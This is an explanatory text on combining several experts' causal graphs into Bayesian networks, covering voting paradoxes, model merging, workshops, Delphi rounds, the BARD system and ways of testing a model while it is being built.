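Separate copies for each expert make less sense in a model of the subject matter. Three experts on famine are talking about the same harvests, so if their graphs differ, they disagree about the world.

### How a majority vote can produce a loop

Bradley and colleagues imagine an aid agency that consults three such experts. Here x stands for crop yields, y for famine and z for political conflict.

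| Expert | Arrows | A plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x→y, y→z | Poor harvests cause famine, and famine causes conflict. |
| 2 | y→z, z→x | Famine causes conflict, and conflict ruins harvests. |
| 3 | z→x, x→y | Conflict ruins harvests, and poor harvests cause famine. |

None of the three experts' graphs contains a loop. But the arrows from harvests to famine, from famine to conflict, and from conflict back to harvests each appear in two of the three graphs, so the majority graph includes all three arrows and contains a loop.

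When a group votes separately on connected questions, the majority's answers can contradict each other, as List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Suppose a panel funds a proposal if and only if it is both feasible and novel. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only feasible, and a third thinks it is only novel. A majority then considers it feasible and a majority considers it novel, but two of the three members vote against funding it.

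If the agency averages the experts' probabilities to avoid voting on arrows, it can lose knowledge the experts share, as Bradley and colleagues show. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are unrelated. One gives each a probability of 0.2, and therefore gives 0.04 for both happening together. The other gives each 0.8, and therefore 0.64 for both. The averages are 0.5 for drought, 0.5 for instability and 0.34 for both, but the last figure would be 0.25 if the two were unrelated. The averages imply that a drought raises the probability of instability from 0.50 to 0.68, which both experts deny. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend settling the graph first and then combining the probabilities in a way that is consistent with it.

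### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. But Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of loop-free graphs the experts might draw.
2. The result never has a loop.
3. The decision on an arrow depends only on the experts' votes on that arrow, and the rule does not favour yes or no. If every expert reversed their vote on the arrow, the decision would also be reversed.
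4. There is no single expert whose graph always becomes the result.

Suppose there are three experts with equal votes. If two votes are enough to include an arrow, the famine experts produce a loop. If two votes are not enough, one vote must be, because the third condition requires that reversing everyone's vote reverses the decision. Three experts who each draw a different one of the famine arrows, and nothing else, would then produce the same loop.

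A project therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Bradley and colleagues keep the second, because researchers widely agree that causal relations contain no loops.

The first condition is unnecessary if the experts agree on the order in which things happen and draw arrows only from earlier to later, because no vote can then create a loop. Such agreement is probably the easiest solution, and it may show that a loop appeared only because the graph left out dates. For example, a poor harvest this year could cause a famine, which causes a conflict, which ruins next year's harvest. The reviewers don't agree on an order, since Reviewer 2 has to judge novelty before feasibility and Reviewer 3 does the opposite.

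Another option is to stop treating yes and no votes equally and require more than a simple majority for each arrow. To guarantee a loop-free result for m variables, the required share of votes must exceed (m − 1)/m. For example, if the combined graph had a loop of four arrows, more than three quarters of the experts would have drawn each one. Fewer than a quarter would have left out any given arrow, so at least one expert must have drawn all four. That expert's own graph would then contain a loop, which is impossible.

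With four variables, an arrow would need ten votes from twelve experts, or all three votes from three reviewers. In general, a threshold short of unanimity is guaranteed to prevent loops only if there are more experts than variables. For the 29-variable graph of urinary infections in children, that would take at least 30 experts. A lower threshold may still produce a graph without loops, which is easy to check. But a high threshold can remove most of the graph, as it does with the reviewers.

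The rule could also look at several arrows together. One such method goes through the arrows in a fixed order and rejects any that would complete a loop. In the famine example, this rejects whichever of the three arrows comes last, so the person who sets the order can choose which arrow to exclude. Another method picks the loop-free graph with the fewest total differences from the experts' graphs. In the famine example, the three experts' own graphs tie, because each differs from each of the other two by two arrows.

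Looking at arrows together also helps when experts agree that one variable affects another but disagree about which variables lie between them. Voting arrow by arrow could then remove every path between the two variables, as it did when the funder kept only the arrows that all three reviewers had drawn. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer no specific rule for it.

Finally, the project could let one trusted expert decide the graph and consult everyone about the probabilities. Bradley and colleagues think this is sometimes an acceptable compromise. It resembles starting from a draft made with one expert, except that the other experts could not change the arrows.

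### Merging only compatible models

Bradley and colleagues start with graphs that all contain the same variables and look for a rule that always gives an answer. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, allow the variables to differ and merge two models only if they are compatible. Roughly, two models are compatible if they agree on how each variable they share depends on the other shared variables. One model may include steps that the other leaves out. The merged model takes the causes of each variable from whichever model describes them in more detail.

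They illustrate this with two models of domestic violence. In the first, violence affects how likely the victim is to call the police, which affects whether there is an arrest. In the second, violence affects arrest directly, and arrest then affects later violence through legal penalties and social disapproval. The merged model takes the path from violence to arrest from the first model and the effects of arrest from the second. The criminologists who published the models had already combined them in this way, without a formal theory.

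The models that Alrajeh and colleagues merge must have matching equations as well as matching arrows. The equations for a shared variable must give the same value whenever the other shared variables are set to the same values. The criminologists gave no equations, so merging their models relies on the assumption that the equations would have matched. When the models do match, the merged model has no loops and preserves the conclusions that each expert could draw.

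Suppose two people interview Reviewer 1 on different days. One draws T→S and N→S. The other also asks about feasibility, and draws T→F, F→S and N→S. These graphs are compatible if they agree on how much a better record changes the score, and the merged graph is then the more detailed one. But the three reviewers' graphs all have the same four variables, so none can add a step that another left out, and they would be compatible only if their arrows were identical.

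Two famine experts in the paper also fail the test. One thinks conflict affects famine only through crop yields, while the other thinks it also has a direct effect. If yields are held fixed, a change in conflict could change the risk of famine in the second expert's model but not in the first's.

Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method meets every condition in the impossibility theorem except the requirement not to favour yes or no, which they consider unreasonable. When two models have the same variables, the merged model includes an arrow only if both experts drew it. They also say that the method meets the first condition, accepting all possible inputs, but in practice it does not, because it gives no merged model when the inputs are incompatible. That seems a sensible choice, because the modeller then learns that the experts disagree, which a vote would hide.

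The modeller can then divide the models into parts, merge the compatible parts and leave the disputed part open. If the dispute affects the decision, the decision-maker keeps several candidate models and gives each a probability, based on her confidence in the experts behind it. Suppose an aid agency gives a probability of 0.7 to one expert's model, in which conflict causes famine by disrupting food distribution, and 0.3 to another's, in which conflict causes famine only by reducing harvests. If protecting food convoys would prevent a famine in the first model and do nothing in the second, the agency should give it a 0.7 chance of working.

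For the reviewers, similar arithmetic has a different meaning. If each proposal goes to one of the three reviewers at random, it has a one-in-three chance of going to Reviewer 2, who rewards reputation directly. The weight of one third then reflects how the funder assigns proposals, so the funder would need the weights even if it were certain that all three graphs were right.

### Experts who attend to different things

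A missing arrow can mean that an expert considered an influence and rejected it, or that she never thought about it. Alrajeh and colleagues' method treats both as disagreement. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) responded to an earlier version of that method by also recording which possible causes of each variable the expert considered.

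In one example, a chemical reaction needs two reactants, A and B. Expert 1 studies the reaction itself, and Expert 2 studies how B is produced. The reaction occurs if the amounts of A and B add up to a certain total. The temperature can be freezing, cool or hot.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of B | Equal to the supply | Equal to the supply, plus 2 if freezing | Expert 2's rule |
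| Total of A and B needed | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 | Expert 1's rule |

Expert 2 never considered whether temperature affects the reaction. Her rule that the total must be at least 5 is what she would have found if she had always worked in a cool laboratory, so Expert 1's model can explain her results. Similarly, Expert 2's model can explain why Expert 1 found that the amount of B equaled the supply, if it was never freezing at the time. The merged model uses each expert's rule for the variable they studied more closely.

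The merged model makes predictions that neither expert could have made alone. Suppose it is freezing, the supply of B is 3, and the scientist sets the amount of A to 4. Expert 1 would expect a total of 7, which is too low for a reaction. In the merged model, the cold raises B to 5 and the total to 9, which is just enough. With A at 3, the total would be 8. Expert 2 would expect a reaction, but the merged model predicts none.

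In Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, one model can explain another's treatment of a variable if it gives the variable the same possible values, includes every cause that the other model includes, and, for each result in the other model, gives the same result under some background condition. They are more doubtful about an explanation that needs a different background condition for every result. For example, "it was always cool" is a better explanation than "the temperature happened to change before each experiment."

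Two models can meet these requirements and still form a loop when combined. Suppose one expert studied only how A affects B and how C affects D, while another studied only how B affects C and how D affects A. Neither has rejected anything the other believes, but together their arrows form a loop. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest a quick check using a single graph that contains all the arrows from both models. If this graph has no loop, the merged model won't have one either. If it does have a loop, the merged model might still be loop-free, because merging can remove some of the arrows.

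An interviewer should record what an expert rejected as well as what she asserted. The variable dictionary already records that Reviewer 2 rejected the arrow N→S. If the interviewer had never asked her about it, its absence from her graph would be no reason to reject the arrow in Reviewer 1's graph.

### Asking many people small questions

All these methods need a graph from each expert, which can take hours of interviewing. In his thesis, Serwylo (2017) identified three things that slow down building Bayesian networks from experts: the logistics of interviewing several people, conflicts between their opinions, and the rapidly growing number of probabilities to ask about. He proposed a workflow that draws on survey research and other fields.

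A survey can divide a graph into questions about pairs of variables and ask many people these questions, so that nobody has to understand the whole graph. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach. It cites a network of 394 variables that another team built from the judgements of roughly 100 people. A network of that size has 77,421 pairs of variables, far too many to ask one person about.

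Lin, Wei and colleagues tried the approach on 20 participants, using a standard test network called Asia. Its eight variables include smoking, a visit to Asia, tuberculosis, lung cancer and breathlessness. The participants read descriptions of the variables but did not see the network. In one kind of question, they said whether there was a direct influence between two variables and, if so, in which direction. In the other, they rated from −10 to 10 how strongly they believed that one variable was upstream of the other, directly or indirectly.

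Some participants gave nearly everything an extreme rating, while others varied their ratings from question to question. Participants broadly agreed on some questions but not others. These results cover only the strength of the ratings, so they do not show how many arrows the group got right.

The researchers also ran simulations with five artificial experts, one good, three moderate and one poor. They tried budgets of 20, 50 and 100 comparisons on networks of 37 and 100 variables. For the smaller network, 100 comparisons cover at most 15 per cent of the 666 possible pairs. Simple averaging recovered some of the correct causal order for both networks, and did so more clearly with more comparisons. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts worked better, but a real project would first have to identify them.

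An order also contains less information than a graph. All three grant reviewers would agree that track record is upstream of the score, which voting on arrows can miss. But the funder could not learn from the order which reviewer rewards reputation directly, and would have to ask the question about direct influence to find out.

People also need to be able to leave a question unanswered. Lin, Wei and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows a lot about smoking and disease but nothing about the effects of travel. If the survey counted her blank answers as "no", she would be voting against the correct arrow from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis. A less accurate general practitioner who answered every question might then have more influence on the result.

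The most serious problem is error that many people share, because averaging cancels mistakes only if they point in different directions. In Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants, readers and observers often shared the same wrong account, so adding more people would have made that account look better supported. Lin, Wei and colleagues suggest repeating questions and asking about imagined changes to expose inconsistent answers, but a shared false belief can produce consistent answers. They also suggest checking the answers with language models, which they describe as imperfect experts with biases of their own.

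Crowds are therefore better suited to models of subjects that many people know something about. Few people besides Reviewer 1 can say how she scores a proposal, so a hundred volunteers would mostly describe how they think reviewers ought to score.

### Why the experts disagree

A vote treats all differences between two graphs the same, but graphs can differ for at least four reasons: the experts use different words, have different cases in mind or work differently, or one graph contains an error. The modeller should find out which reason explains a difference before choosing a rule for combining the graphs.

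Two experts may use the same word for different things. Alrajeh and colleagues assume that a shared variable name always refers to the same phenomenon, and say their method cannot handle cases where it doesn't. The reviewers' use of "novelty" could easily break this assumption. Suppose Reviewer 2 calls an idea novel if nobody has tried it, while Reviewer 3 calls it novel only if it would be a real advance. The modeller should then replace N with two variables, "untried" and "advance". Reviewer 2's arrow now runs from "untried" to feasibility and Reviewer 3's from feasibility to "advance", so the loop between F and N disappears, although neither reviewer has changed her mind. The modeller should remove differences of this kind when merging the graphs, and can find them by comparing the definitions in the variable dictionaries.

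Other experts mean the same thing but have different cases in mind. Alrajeh and colleagues give an example based on a study of radicalisation in American prisons. One expert describes prisons in Texas and the other a prison in Pennsylvania. They agree that disorder contributes to radicalisation, but the Pennsylvania expert attributes disorder to corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. The Texas expert attributes it to rapid growth in the number of inmates, the use of inmates to help keep order, and deprivation. They may not disagree, and a larger model could include all six causes, but neither expert has said what happens when, for example, a prison has both corrupt staff and rapid growth.

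Reviewer 1 might be thinking of large projects, where the team's experience shows whether the schedule is realistic, and Reviewer 2 of small pilot studies. Asking both about the same proposals would show whether they still differ. If they don't, the merged graph needs a variable for project type. The modeller should keep what each reviewer said about her own cases and remove only the apparent conflict.

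Voting is best at handling errors. If three experts each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong about an arrow, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about one time in ten. What counts as an error depends on what the model describes. A false belief about harvests is an error in a model of famine, and merging should remove it where it can. But if Reviewer 2 is wrong that new ideas are harder to carry out, her belief still lowers her scores, so N→F belongs in the model of her judgement. The errors to remove from a model of judgement are mistakes about how the reviewer judges, whether the reviewer or the interviewer made them. For example, Reviewer 3's chain, T→F→N→S, may be only the order of the boxes on the form. The other reviewers' votes can't settle this, because they aren't evidence about how Reviewer 3 judges. The modeller has to ask her again, or test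 the disputed arrow by changing one detail of a proposal.

If the difference remains after these checks, the reviewers probably judge in different ways, and merging their graphs should not remove that difference. A majority graph would describe a common practice that does not exist. A graph with everybody's arrows would make each reviewer seem to ignore influences that matter only to other reviewers, as the pooled checklist in the colonoscopy study may have done to the surgeons.

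If the funder wants the reviewers to score in the same way, it could ask them to agree on a graph in a joint session. That graph would be a plan for how to score, and would model their judgement only if they followed it.

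## Settling the model in a joint session

In a joint session, several experts examine and revise a model together, led by a facilitator. They can hear objections, explain what they meant, and suggest variables that nobody had drawn, whereas merging their graphs on paper can only draw on the variables and arrows they have already supplied.

Suppose the funder brings its three reviewers together to agree on how they should score proposals. Reviewer 1 objects to Reviewer 2's arrow from track record to score (T→S) because it seems to reward reputation for its own sake. Reviewer 2 answers that even sound plans run into trouble, and experienced teams find a way round it. The facilitator adds a variable for the team's judged ability to recover (R), with the arrows T→R and R→S. He then asks whether track record would still affect the score if everybody knew how well the team would recover. Reviewer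 2 says no, so the path T→R→S replaces T→S. No voting rule could have produced this path, because none of the reviewers' three graphs included R.

The new path is poor evidence of how Reviewer 2 has been scoring until now. She explained it in front of a colleague who had just criticised her, and she may have thought of the explanation on the spot. The facilitator should keep her earlier graph as the model of her past judgement and record R as part of the plan the reviewers have agreed on.

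### Running the session

The modellers who worked on COVID-19 describe how they ran such meetings in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and in a later account of their method, which they call causal knowledge engineering. Well before the meeting, Mascaro and colleagues use a rough first draft of the graph, which they call a "straw model", to find out where the subject is likely to be difficult. They then send the experts the goals of the session, a short introduction to causal graphs, a summary of the model so far and a request for useful literature. Because some experts will drop out, they advise contacting six to eight if the session needs four to six.

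Mascaro and colleagues also tried sending out long surveys. The first had about 100 questions, and many experts struggled with it because the right answers depended on details that the questions left out. They later sent background material that pointed out the issues in dispute instead, and left the discussion for the meeting.

The meeting starts from a stripped-down version of this draft, called the starting graph. The facilitator first explains the model's purpose and how to read it. The explanation should take no more than 15 minutes of a one-hour meeting. A larger group needs a meeting of about two hours. The COVID-19 facilitators first asked what question the model should answer, then which variables mattered, and then what the direct causes and effects of each variable were. Coordinators who knew some medicine and some modelling helped the medical experts and modellers understand each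 other.

The facilitator edits the graph on a shared screen while people talk. In the COVID-19 workshops, the experts often asked to rename a variable, split it in two or merge it with another. The facilitator also typed notes onto the variables and arrows for everyone to see. Mascaro and colleagues noticed that this encouraged the experts to help build the model instead of only answering questions about it.

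Notes are particularly useful for recording dissent. Some COVID-19 patients had dangerously little oxygen in their blood but did not feel short of breath. One hypothesis was that the virus affected the nervous system and suppressed the feeling of needing air. The modellers thought this too speculative for an arrow, so they described it in a note published with the graph. Without that note, readers would have taken the missing arrow as a rejection of the idea.

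The team records the meeting and has it transcribed. Mascaro and colleagues suggest that the facilitator read each note aloud while typing it, so that anyone who later wonders about an arrow can search the transcript for the note's wording. Immediately after each COVID-19 workshop, the team spent 30 to 60 minutes comparing what they had understood. They then tidied the graph, looked for gaps, and wrote to individual experts or arranged to meet them.

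The pandemic forced the team to hold all its meetings online, and it still holds most of them that way. Online meetings cost less, fit more easily into a doctor's day and give the facilitator more control over what people are looking at. The main loss is the free conversation people have when they are in the same room, including during breaks.

### Interviews first or workshops first

*Central venous catheter infections* (Schults, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a causal graph of bloodstream infections in patients with a tube in a large vein, for example for chemotherapy. To build it, the team interviewed clinicians one by one and then held a workshop. The COVID-19 team held its workshop before the individual interviews.

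| | Catheter infections | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | From published research and the team's earlier work | From the team's earlier models of infection |
| First stage | 11 interviews of about 45 minutes | 7 workshops with 26 experts, 106 hours of their time |
| Second stage | 1 online workshop with 17 participants | 15 one-to-one meetings with 15 experts, 20 hours of their time |
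| Afterwards | Emails about the variable dictionary, then simplification by the research team | All participants could inspect the models before publication |
| Main result | One graph with 30 variables | Two graphs, one of the lungs and one of complications in other organs |

In the catheter project, Schults and colleagues interviewed three nurses and eight doctors from several specialties and from Australia, Japan and France. A workshop then reviewed the interview findings and the team's first graph. The workshop had six nurses, eight doctors, two pharmacists and a genomic scientist, so at least three of the nurses, both pharmacists and the genomic scientist had not been interviewed. The workshop experts therefore cannot have been a subset of the interviewees, as Schults and colleagues describe them.

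The finished graph has one variable for bacteria in the bloodstream and another for the diagnosis of a catheter infection. Doctors can miss an infection if they never order a blood test, and they can blame the catheter for bacteria that came from somewhere else. In a trial of a new dressing, researchers who count every bloodstream infection will include some that no dressing could have prevented, and may fail to notice that the dressing works. They could instead count catheter removals, since several kinds of harm lead to removal, but the decision to remove a catheter depends partly on the practitioner.

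The 35 experts in the COVID-19 project spent a combined 126 hours in workshops and one-to-one meetings, compared with roughly eight hours of interviews and a single workshop for the catheter project. The team began with four models and kept none in its original form. The immune system was so contentious that the team put that model aside, and they narrowed the model of diagnosis to a model of testing.

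In 11 of the 15 one-to-one meetings, an expert reviewed a graph from a workshop, and in ten of these the expert had not helped to build it. The team counted it as support for the graph if these newcomers' answers did not differ much from the original group's.

Starting with interviews protects against experts influencing each other. A junior nurse can describe how infections start without knowing what a senior consultant thinks, and her view is on record even if she says nothing in the workshop. However, the catheter interviews were not completely independent, because their purpose was to refine a graph that the team had already drawn. Ending with a workshop lets the group make the final decisions. Schults and colleagues don't report any later review by outsiders, although the newcomers at the workshop may have served a similar purpose.

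Starting with workshops makes sense when nobody understands the whole subject. In early 2020, lung specialists, heart specialists and immunologists each knew a different part of what COVID-19 might be doing, and a group could connect the parts quickly. The later meetings protected against a mistake that everybody in the workshops had come to share. A newcomer shown a finished graph may still accept it too easily, because a wrong arrow is easier to spot than a missing one. Asking for her own account before showing her the graph would be a stronger check.

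Mascaro and colleagues now think some interviews should come earlier, either before the surveys, to catch badly framed questions, or before the workshops, to give them more structure. A project with enough time could interview a few experts, hold a workshop, and then show the result to people who weren't involved in either.

### When the model is of a judgement

Both projects mainly modelled the subject matter, though the catheter graph also includes the doctors' suspicions, diagnoses and decisions. The practical advice about materials, live editing and notes also applies to a model of a judgement, but the advice about reaching agreement and checking the result takes more care to apply.

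A fourth reviewer cannot check a graph of how Reviewer 1 scores proposals the way a new lung specialist can check another specialist's claim about lungs, because the graph describes Reviewer 1 and not a subject they both study. She can say that the graph is clear, or that she works the same way, but only Reviewer 1's own reports and scores are evidence about Reviewer 1. Two reviewers with different graphs may also both be right about themselves, whereas if two doctors disagree about whether the virus reaches the lungs through the blood, at least one of them is wrong.

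The session can also change the judgement it is meant to describe. Reviewer 2 may stop rewarding reputation once she has heard her colleagues object to it, whereas a workshop about lungs doesn't change how lungs work. A funder that wants to know how its reviewers have been scoring must therefore interview them before they meet.

The facilitator should therefore tell the reviewers which kind of graph they are working on. "Does track record affect your score?" and "Should it?" are easy to confuse in a lively discussion, and someone who answers the second question may seem to have answered the first. It would help to ask the two questions in separate halves of the meeting and to keep the two graphs in separate files.

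### How groups go wrong

Groups often do better than individuals, but research on group decisions has identified several common faults. People defer to colleagues of higher status. They anchor, staying too close to whatever they saw or heard first. They agree too early, to be polite or to finish on time. They leave the hard thinking to others, or get stuck in unproductive arguments.

Deference is a particular danger when one of the experts is eminent. If the most distinguished reviewer speaks first and says that novelty alone should set the score, the others may decide that their doubts about feasibility are not worth mentioning. The usual remedy is to collect everyone's views privately before the discussion. The interviews have already done this, so the facilitator can bring the separate graphs to the meeting. Leaving the names off the graphs can help in a larger panel, but in a panel of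 three the others will probably guess who drew T→S.

Anchoring on the starting graph is harder to prevent, because the graph saves so much time. In the COVID-19 team's early workshops, however, experts occasionally discarded everything in it except the variables at its two ends, because they thought COVID-19 behaved so differently from the diseases the graph was based on. The modellers also prepared a template for how the immune response unfolds over time and checked it with one expert. Its assumptions about timing made it hard to describe events correctly in the workshop, and the team had to abandon it early.

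The experts noticed these problems, but they are more likely to miss an arrow that is plausible but wrong. Mascaro and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this risk. When experts' opinions varied widely, as they did on the immune system, the team began with an almost empty graph. In other projects, the team has revealed the starting graph a piece at a time, so that the experts could comment on each part before taking in the whole. It might also help if the person who drew the starting graph did not lead the discussion, since people tend to defend their own work.

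Premature agreement is difficult to detect during a meeting because it looks just like real agreement. In the COVID-19 project, one-to-one meetings let experts disagree without being rude or holding everyone up, and the team found them better than workshops for resolving persistent disputes. A facilitator who can hold only one meeting could ask each participant to write down, at the end, which arrow they trust least. If several people name the same arrow, the group agreed less than it seemed to.

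### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi technique combines several of these remedies. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) list its defining features in *Individuals vs. BARD*. The participants, who never meet, answer anonymously, see feedback from the rest of the group, and can revise their answers. A facilitator or a formula then combines the answers.

Suppose the funder asks its reviewers how likely a feasible but unoriginal proposal should be to get a high score. They privately answer 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The facilitator sends back all three numbers and the reasons for them, without names. The reviewer who said 0.1 reads that the funder also needs to support routine follow-up studies, and raises her answer to 0.3. Nobody knows she has changed her mind, so she doesn't lose face.

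For short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, Delphi has generally done better than open discussion or simply combining the participants' first answers. A causal graph is a much more complicated answer than a number. With 20 variables, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible arrows, counting both directions, so if the facilitator asked about every arrow in each of three rounds, each expert would face 1,140 questions.

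Even that assumes everybody already knows what the variables are. Mascaro and colleagues regard finding them as the hardest part, especially the ones nobody can observe directly. Each new variable can also make existing arrows unnecessary, as R did to T→S, so the list of questions changes while the experts are still answering it. Most experts also need a modeller's help to express what they know as a graph, which they can't get when filling in a form alone. Mascaro and colleagues had little success with highly structured methods. They argue that a one-to-one meeting gives the expert this help and keeps much of the benefit of an anonymous round, because she speaks without the group present.

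Korb and colleagues describe a choice between two unsatisfactory designs. If each participant finishes a whole graph before seeing anyone else's, participants cannot learn from each other as they work, and they then have several complicated graphs to compare. If the group instead completes anonymous rounds on the variables, then the arrows, then the probabilities, it cannot easily go back when participants notice a missing variable while drawing the arrows.

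These objections apply to building a graph from scratch. Once a session has produced a graph with a few disputed arrows, each dispute is a yes-or-no question that anonymous rounds can settle well. The facilitator would only have to check that the answers do not create a loop.

### BARD

BARD, short for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, is a web application in which a small group builds a Bayesian network. Researchers developed it for a US government programme seeking better ways to analyse intelligence. Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) describe it in *BARD* as a complete system for people with no experience of such networks, including short courses and a tool that explains the network in words. Some of the team had already proposed, in an epidemiological case study, using Delphi-style rounds to draw the graph. BARD was the first system to use them for a whole model, including the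 variables and probabilities.

The participants first study the problem, then choose variables, draw arrows, fill in probabilities, try the network out on particular scenarios and write a report. At each step, they have to work alone and publish their answer before they can see anybody else's. They can then discuss the answers, revise their own and return to earlier steps whenever they like, which avoids the rigid rounds of ordinary Delphi. But because participants see each other's work directly rather than a facilitator's summary, some of the influence that Delphi is meant to remove may return.

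Korb and colleagues tested BARD with 256 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university. They assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD. The other 58 worked alone with ordinary office software and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks. One had the same pattern as the swollen ankles in Shachter and Heckerman's example, where evidence for one cause makes another less likely. Another involved deciding how much weight to give a second piece of evidence when its errors may have the same source as those of the first. Markers gave points for correct answers and for sound reasons.

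| Problem | Maximum score | Individuals, average | BARD teams, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory problem | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Competing causes, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Competing causes, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Related evidence, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Related evidence, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Korb and colleagues found large differences, with advantages of 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores across the three problems. About half of the participants in each condition had dropped out by the final week, but few teams were lost, because the remaining members carried on.

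The main weakness is that the experiment compared teams using BARD with individuals working without it. A team has an advantage even without special software, because it can hand in its best member's work. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working alone will typically score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The teams had about five active members each week, and their facilitators could submit whichever report seemed best. Much of the BARD teams' advantage could therefore have come from picking a good report, if they could recognise one. Korb and colleagues did not test groups with ordinary software, though they think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten BARD on these problems.

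Two earlier experiments tried to separate the effects. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* reports one by Cruz and colleagues, in which people used BARD alone. They scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than individuals with a word processor, so building the network seems to help by itself. In the other experiment, people drew a graph and then saw several more, which they believed came from their group. They improved their own graphs by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the researchers had collected and selected the graphs beforehand, so a real group might have offered worse examples.

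The experiments show that BARD helps people to reason from facts they have been given, but they do not test whether it can capture expert judgement. The problems had correct answers, and their descriptions included all the probabilities that the participants needed. A panel of reviewers has to supply the facts themselves, including some that they have never put into words.

### An expert and a questioner

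A conversation between two people avoids many of the faults of groups and may also bring out more than an ordinary interview. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) pairs an expert in the subject with a knowledge engineer who questions her. Zou and Xu call this a "dual-expert" dialogue, although the engineer is not an expert in the subject. They aimed to produce written-out reasoning for training language models, not causal graphs.

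They think that choosing the right pair matters more than writing a good script, so they don't prescribe any questions. Both people must care more about getting the reasoning right than about looking clever. The questioner should know enough to follow the expert, but not so much that he takes the same things for granted. The two should talk as equals, without honorifics, since an expert who feels she is performing will give polished conclusions instead of showing how she reached them. The questioner decides when to stop, because the expert would stop as soon as her reasoning seemed obvious to her.

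The hardest questions to ask change something the expert has relied on but not mentioned. Suppose Reviewer 1 says she believes a schedule because the team has built such a device before. When she finishes, the questioner asks what she would think if the engineer who built it had since left. If she would no longer believe the schedule, the team's record matters to her only as a sign of who will do the work, and the graph needs a variable for that. This is like asking whether her verdict would change if one cue changed, except that the questioner has to notice a cue she has not named.

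Zou and Xu also let the questioner deliberately suggest a wrong conclusion so that the expert will correct it. When the aim is a causal graph, this is as risky as any other leading question, because a tired or polite expert may just agree.

To test the method, Xu talked through 20 creative decisions about fiction with Zou asking questions, and also wrote out his reasoning on the same topics alone. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the results blind on a scale from 1 to 5.

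| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Stating hidden assumptions | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Considering what would change the conclusion | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The difference in naturalness is huge, but it shows little more than that edited speech still reads like speech. The scoring guide defined a natural text as one that preserved hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which are all common in speech and which Zou and Xu deliberately kept when they edited the transcripts.

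The score for hidden assumptions matters most for a causal graph, and the questioner made no measurable difference to it. Zou and Xu suggest that the models may have given the written texts credit for technical terms that only hinted at an assumption. They also note that neither of them had trained in this kind of questioning. The experiment involved only one pair of people, who had invented the method themselves, so it cannot show whether a better questioner would have brought out more.

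## Testing the model while it is being built

Formative testing means testing a model while it is being built, to improve it. It is most useful when the model fails, because the modeller can see from the failure what to change. A final test, by contrast, measures how good the finished model is. Four tests are available, and a model can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Question for Reviewer 1's graph | What a failure suggests |
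|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does she agree that it describes how she scores? | The interviewer misunderstood her |
| Typical cases | Does it give sensible results for ordinary and extreme proposals? | A probability is badly off, or an arrow is missing |
| New cases | Does it predict her scores for proposals that nobody used to build it? | A cue is missing, or its effect is the wrong size |
| Changed cue | Does her score move when one cue changes, as the arrows imply? | An arrow is missing, superfluous or misplaced |

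### Why recognition is the weakest test

Modellers often just ask the experts whether the model looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, call this face validity, a term from psychological testing, and consider it the weakest kind of evidence. They point out that experts seldom disagree with their own judgement.

When the model is of a judgement, the expert may also approve an account that is false. If Reviewer 1 worked out her account from ideas about how reviewers ought to score, she will check the graph against those same ideas and find that it fits. Her approval is therefore evidence that the interviewer recorded her account faithfully, but not that it is true. An objection is more informative, since it usually means that the interviewer or coder got something wrong.

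Pitchforth and Mengersen describe a harder version of the test, in which experts see several plausible models and must pick the right one. The modeller could show Reviewer 1 all three reviewers' graphs without saying whose is whose. If she finds all three convincing, her approval of her own graph was weak evidence that the graph is right.

### Typical and extreme cases

The modeller can also test the model without data by entering extreme cases whose results are obvious. Pitchforth and Mengersen give an example from their model of how Australian airports process arriving passengers. If the number of passengers is zero, the model should give a probability of 1 that nobody is processed.

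For Reviewer 1, the invented probabilities from earlier give these results:

| Proposal | Probability of a high score |
|---|---|
| Strong team, novel idea | 0.78 |
| Weak team, novel idea | 0.54 |
| Strong team, familiar idea | 0.41 |
| Weak team, familiar idea | 0.23 |

The order is plausible, but suppose she says she hardly ever gives a high score to a familiar idea from a weak team. Most of the 0.23 is the product of the 0.4 probability that she finds a weak team's plan feasible and the 0.50 probability that a feasible but familiar idea scores high. At least one of these probabilities is probably too high, and the modeller can ask her about each.

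In *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain*, Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2021) tried out their whole procedure on three clinicians from their own team before recruiting anyone else. They then entered invented patients into the model, some with signs of serious disease and some with ordinary back pain, and it behaved roughly as the clinicians expected. The researchers acknowledged that testing a model inside the team that built it is biased.

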